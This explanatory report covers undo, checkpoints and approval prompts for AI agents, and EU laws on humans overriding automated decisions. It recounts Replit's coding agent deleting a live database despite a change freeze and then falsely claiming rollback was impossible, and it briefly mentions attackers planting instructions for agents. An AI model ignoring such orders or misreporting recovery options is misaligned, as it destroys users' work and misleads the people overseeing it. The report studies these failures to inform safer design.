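| What the colleague did | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
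|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Edited a different paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. The experiment therefore shows how each method behaves, but not how often such conflicts arise. It did not test simultaneous edits. If the software could not save a copy before an edit, it treated the edit as R4 and did not make it.

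Similar problems appeared in Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code. In the ordinary case, a standard command reversed an agent's commit (a saved set of changes). If the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the record that the merge was under way. If a colleague had made a later commit, undoing the most recent commit removed the colleague's from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

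An agent created a table in a database, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted that row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have shown a perfect recovery.

Sometimes preparation makes a seemingly permanent change reversible. The database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested makes each update final before it returns a result, so the database's own rollback command can't undo it. But when they had saved the old value, they could write it back, provided nobody had changed that row in the meantime. If somebody had, the reversal left the newer value in place.

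Whether lost work can be recovered also depends on the user's software. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

### No reduction in approval prompts

Waghmare and Sufi's system lets agents make restorable changes freely, but it did not reduce approval prompts when applied to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have produced 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Both come to about 1.6 prompts per run.

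Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Most of the runs were customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies, where few actions affect only a private file. A coding agent that mainly edits one project might benefit more.

The system did better on runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. It would have asked about the harmful action in all 29 runs where the researchers could identify one, while the simple rule would have asked in 18. All 11 additional cases came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data, so they are not evidence that sorting changes by reversibility catches more attacks.

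### How agents save and restore checkpoints

Some agents save checkpoints, which are records of an earlier state to which they can return. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that works like this:

1. Each time the model decides what to do, the software saves the text the model is working from and records any changes to the files in the project folder.
2. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it tried and what it learned.
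3. The software restores the files and the text to that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalog its files, including six deliberately damaged test files that had to stay exactly as they were. A wrong setting caused the catalog program to overwrite them. An agent that carried on from there never recreated the files' exact contents. Another agent started from scratch after each failure, which restored the test files but erased its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program, kept its repairs and completed the task.

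Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the completion rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the rate rose less, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. When the researchers restored the text but not the files, the rate on the 82 tasks fell to 43.9 percent, well below the rate for an agent that never went back. The agent was presumably working from a description of the project that no longer matched the files.

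Here the agent decided when to go back, helped by an automatic checker that identified the first unmet requirement after each failed attempt. The gains therefore can't be compared directly with those from human takeover of web agents, and they don't show that a person would choose the right checkpoint. Most office work also has no such checker.

AgentRewind restores only the project folder. If the agent has sent a message or placed an order through an outside service, returning to a checkpoint does not undo it. The message or order is not sent again, however, because the software restores the earlier steps from a record without rerunning them.

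Research on recovery is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, and found only 27 that offered any form of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it took. Some of the 27 describe systems that can only correct a stored fact, while others describe systems that can reverse steps in a task or, most rarely, effects in the outside world. The researchers selected the works to map the field, so the count is not an estimate of how many commercial agents can undo their actions. However, they searched specifically for work on rollback, which makes the low number stronger evidence that such research is uncommon.

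### The database that Replit's agent deleted

A person may also fail to use a rollback that would work, as nearly happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the app used one database for both development and live data, so nothing prevented the agent from deleting it.

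When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. Both statements were false. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's instructions, a rollback would also reverse changes to the database. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, performed the rollback and got his data back.

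Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin did it himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the agent's false claim that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, even though it quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had backups.

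The old data still existed and, by most accounts, Lemkin could restore it himself. He lacked only reliable information about his options. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer was a guess. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A safer design would show the available restore points on a screen that doesn't depend on the model, just as a reliable stop button must work even when the model doesn't follow instructions.

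Replit responded by separating development and production databases, giving the agent access to the documentation and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's current guide, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, shows that the user still has to know what a rollback covers. By default, a rollback leaves the database unchanged. The user can choose to include the development database, but must restore the production database separately.

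A Replit rollback also removes every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own code edits, just as restoring a whole saved copy did in the file experiments. The user can recover those edits by moving forward again, but once she makes new changes, the later checkpoints become part of a separate branch of the project's history.

Restore points may also expire. Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, said it kept a history of changes for up to seven days in most cases. A user who finds a corrupted record more than a week after the damage may have no earlier version to restore.

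### Approving actions or reversing mistakes

Reversing an agent's mistakes can take less time than approving each action in advance. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and three are wrong. If a person needs 15 seconds to approve or refuse each action, she spends 25 minutes. If she lets the agent act and needs two minutes to reverse each mistake, she spends six minutes.

The advantage depends on noticing the mistakes quickly and being able to undo them. Suppose she reverses two mistakes in the usual time but discovers the third a week later, after colleagues have used the wrong figure in their own reports. Or suppose the third was an email to the wrong customer, which she can't take back and has to spend an hour putting right with apologies and calls.

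| What happens to the third mistake | Approving every action | Reversing mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| She notices it at once and reverses it | 1,500 seconds | 360 seconds |
| She notices it late and needs 25 minutes to repair it | 1,500 seconds | 1,740 seconds |
| She can't undo it and needs an hour to deal with the effects | 1,500 seconds | 3,840 seconds |

The figures for reversal also leave out the time she spends looking for mistakes. In the first row, she can spend up to 1,140 seconds on this, or about 11 seconds per action, before approval becomes faster. Skimming a list of changed files may take much less than that, but checking every figure in a report may take more.

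The table favors approval in another way, because it assumes that she catches every mistake when a prompt appears. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *k* the share of wrong actions she stops when asked, *a* the time a prompt takes, and *C* the cost of a mistake that goes ahead, in seconds of work. Asking first saves time on average only if

*pkC* > *a*.

If *p* is 3 percent, *a* is 15 seconds and she stops every wrong action, a prompt is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 500 seconds. If she stopped only 13.6 percent of wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, a mistake would have to waste more than an hour. Inattention also makes reversal less effective, since physicians and teachers often failed to notice an AI's errors even while reviewing its work.

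Approval and reversal work best together. If five of the 100 actions are irreversible, approving only those five takes 75 seconds. Reversing three mistakes among the other 95 takes 360 seconds, for a total of 435. This approach is close to the rule Waghmare and Sufi suggest, and it depends on classifying the actions correctly. If the software misclassifies an R4 action as R1, the user will get no prompt and will be unable to reverse it.

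### Whether undo makes people trust an agent

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of undo alone on users' trust. The closest study, *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), had 37 people in China supervise an agent through two interfaces. One was a chat window beside a view of the agent's screen. The other, TaskVM, listed what the agent should change, what it should leave alone and what the applications currently showed. TaskVM also had checkpoints and a rollback button, and marked each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible.

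The agent replayed recorded actions, so it performed the same with both interfaces. Participants trusted it more with TaskVM than with the chat interface (5.54 compared with 4.36 on a seven-point scale) and felt more able to stop, redirect and correct it (5.56 compared with 4.63). Eleven people used rollback at least once with TaskVM, compared with two with the chat interface. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks came in tasks that did not require one.

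People evidently wanted to undo things when the interface made it easy. But TaskVM also displayed more information and offered other controls, any of which could have raised trust. Despite the higher trust, participants' corrections were no more successful, with 18 of 35 scored interventions having the intended result with each interface. That comparison is doubtful, because no participant succeeded with both interfaces and only one failed with both. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance and may reflect how the researchers assigned or scored the tasks.

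Users can also trust an undo button more than its reliability warrants. In a separate automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it, while two ordinary agents never did. A user who relied on the button would have been wrong in the other two trials.

*Assistant or Actor* gives indirect evidence that reversibility matters. Students trusted their agent least with email, which they could not unsend. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking, including one who acknowledged having told it to send the email once it was written. High stakes alone did not have this effect. In the task with the highest stakes, the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit. Trust averaged 3.80 out of 5, close to its level for the low-stakes tasks, and students had much less desire to approve the agent's actions than with email. The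 agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting anything.

Unlike the other tasks, the email was permanent and went to a professor whose opinion mattered to the student. Researchers could separate these two effects by letting only some users cancel the message for a minute after the agent sends it.

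## European law on the power to override

If software wrongly suspends a courier's account, she depends on someone at the company to restore it. Three European laws affect whether anyone there can or must do so. The AI Act regulates how companies design and use high-risk AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without a person. The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers.

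### What the AI Act requires

The override rules apply only to high-risk systems, which the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, grading students, triaging emergency patients, recruiting staff, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. The triage system that Levin and colleagues studied would therefore be high-risk in a European hospital, but a coding agent usually would not.

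Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

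- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

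Article 14 doesn't limit how much effort an override can require. A provider might argue that an override requiring a long form and a supervisor's signature satisfies the law, though a regulator could reply that people can't oversee a system effectively under those conditions. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the Greek teachers distrusted AI and still accepted its harsh grades.

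Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if it seems to present a serious risk. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. But Article 26 does not expressly forbid an employer from punishing someone for overriding the system.

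### Postponed until December 2027

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The EU adopted this amendment on July 8, and it entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

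Under the Act's grace period, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply remains exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company that buys an account-suspension tool in 2027 may therefore be able to use it for years without an override that meets Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Standards could settle practical questions that Article 14 leaves open, such as how quickly an override must work. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guideline on the article.

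### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

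The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has limited an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which is to have a person formally make the decision. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions.

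The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the law firm TLT, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases." The court was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind the score and the bank could not have explained it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

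After SCHUFA, what people usually do with a score matters, not only whether they could have departed from it. The court set no percentage, however, and a low override rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless. The case also involved two separate organizations, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when an employee approves a recommendation from her own company's software.

The largest recent penalty under Article 22 did not settle that question. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of European privacy regulators, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022,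 and the authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

The CNIL, the French regulator, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these counted as automated decisions because nobody was involved in making them. Uber disputes part of this and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary suspensions were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Even if the fine survives the appeal, it will not show how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

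### The Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one, so a platform can't avoid most of its rules by saying that its software only gives advice. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. It makes no exception for brief suspensions. The requirement could slow a platform's response to real fraud, because someone must be on duty to decide.

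Article 10 also requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee the software and to give them the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. It protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Neither the AI Act nor California's law on insurance reviews has such a clause. A platform that disciplined its reviewers for reopening too many accounts would probably break Article 10, though a reviewer might find it hard to prove why she was punished. If a platform worker shows facts suggesting that she was dismissed for using her rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason, but the directive doesn't expressly extend this rule to reviewers.

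At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker or her representative may then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. The contact person needs enough authority to clarify the facts and reasons, but not necessarily to reverse the decision. Article 11 also does not require the reviewer to be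 someone other than the person who made the decision.

Reviews may matter a great deal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, and American platforms may make different mistakes from European ones.

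### Four countries met the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the EU's 27 member states had until December 2, 2026 to have theirs in force. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported for the news site EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in a Hungarian summary of that report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, not including Lithuania.

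Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. France's labor minister had said his country would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. The Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a directive on whistleblowers.

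The delay matters because, as a rule, a worker can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin can rely on the GDPR, which applies without a national law, but she can't yet demand a reply within two weeks under Article 11 of the directive.

### A suspended courier under the three laws

Suppose flooded streets force a courier in Milan to make long detours. The delivery platform's software classifies the detours as fraud and suspends her account on Monday, December 7, 2026. This is a broken-leg case because she knows about the flood, which is missing from the software's data.

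Italy has implemented the directive. If its law follows the directive's minimum rules, the platform has already broken them by letting software decide alone. It also owes her written reasons on December 7. If she requests a review on December 10, the platform must reply by December 24.

If a decision violates a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, which in her case means by December 21. It has two weeks to reply from the day she asks for a review, so unless she asked on the first day, a platform that took the full two weeks could miss the deadline for restoring her account. Reopening the account would not bring back two weeks of lost earnings, but the directive also gives her a right to seek compensation.

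| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it protect her now? | Yes, throughout the EU | Yes, in Italy, but not yet in most member states | No, the high-risk duties begin on December 2, 2027 |
| Who can reverse the suspension? | A person at the platform | Oversight staff with authority to override | The people whom the platform assigns to oversight |
| Can she demand a review? | Yes, if software alone made the decision | Yes, even if software only supported the decision | No, but she will be able to ask for an explanation |
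| By when? | One month for a response, or up to three if the case is complex | Two weeks for a reply, and two weeks from the suspension for a correction | No deadline for her case |

If an employee had confirmed the suspension after a glance at the fraud score, the platform could argue that a human had made the decision and that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. The courier could reply, citing SCHUFA, that the employee had drawn strongly on the score. Under the directive, she could demand a review whether or not Article 22 applied.

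Self-employed couriers may have fewer rights, because the review rules in Article 11 exclude business users as defined in a separate EU regulation. Broadly, these are people who offer their own goods or services to consumers through a platform. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions still covers these workers.

Enforcement can also be slow. The French complaint that led to the Uber fine dates from 2020, six years before the decision. A fine of that size may deter other companies, but it doesn't restore a driver's account or pay her for the time she was locked out. A group that helped the French drivers is preparing a class action for compensation.

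### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

These laws assume that a person with the right powers will correct bad decisions. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputed this in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. People accept wrong outputs, override correct ones, and do not reliably remove an algorithm's biases. Explanations and training do not solve the problem.

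Green also argues that the policies can do harm. A requirement for human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem safe, so officials can adopt a system they would otherwise have to reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing, partly because the judges were free to depart from them. When such a system fails, officials can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

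A small calculation shows when this harm outweighs the benefit. Let *s* be the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct. Let *g* be the proportional increase in wrong decisions because the promise of oversight encourages an agency to use a worse system, or to use it more widely. The number of uncorrected decisions changes by a factor of

(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*),

so oversight helps only if *g* < *s* / (1 − *s*). If reviewers correct 20 percent of wrong decisions, a 25 percent increase in such decisions cancels the benefit. If they correct half, the number would have to double. The experiments with physicians and teachers suggest that *s* can be low, but *g* is much harder to measure. Green's examples show that officials use human oversight to defend disputed systems, not how many more of those systems they adopt.

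Other evidence supports Green's doubts about bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes experiments by the European Commission's research center with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that design. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

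As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm before it does so. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Green would therefore still accept human oversight if agencies first showed that it works.

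### Why a legal power still matters

The usual reply is that a legal power to override is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, because a reviewer without it can't correct the mistakes they notice. The EDPS takes this view, following Sterz, Baum and colleagues. It also agrees with much of Green's criticism and warns organizations not to use reviewers as an excuse for deploying a poor system.

From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centers sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could reclassify people, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The formal authority to override achieved little there, as Green would expect. But a rule like Article 10's protection from reprisal would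 have given advisers something to cite when their managers told them not to override.

Approving a system in advance also can't replace having people who can intervene later. A review before launch might not have found the software fault in Allegheny County, where workers limited the damage by departing from the incorrect scores.

The EDPS describes a scheme by the legal scholar Johann Laux that combines the two approaches. Laux assumes that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested, and adds checks on them. Organizations would have to justify their systems, rotate people through oversight roles, involve several people in decisions, and test their oversight and publish the results. People could also challenge decisions in court.

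European law already contains parts of such a scheme. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing an automated system or changing it substantially, and must evaluate its effects every two years. Consultation gives workers a say but not the power of approval that Green wants the public to have over government algorithms.

Regulators could bring the AI Act closer to Green's standard by asking for evidence that overseers catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines the difficulties. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff attended a course, but they need a test with real users to see whether people use the button when they should. Such tests cost more, and a good result in one workplace may not hold in another.

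The EDPS describes airport security software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then shows the screener whether she caught them. A delivery platform could test its reviewers the same way, by inserting invented fraud cases in which the courier is plainly innocent and counting how many of the suspensions they refuse to confirm.
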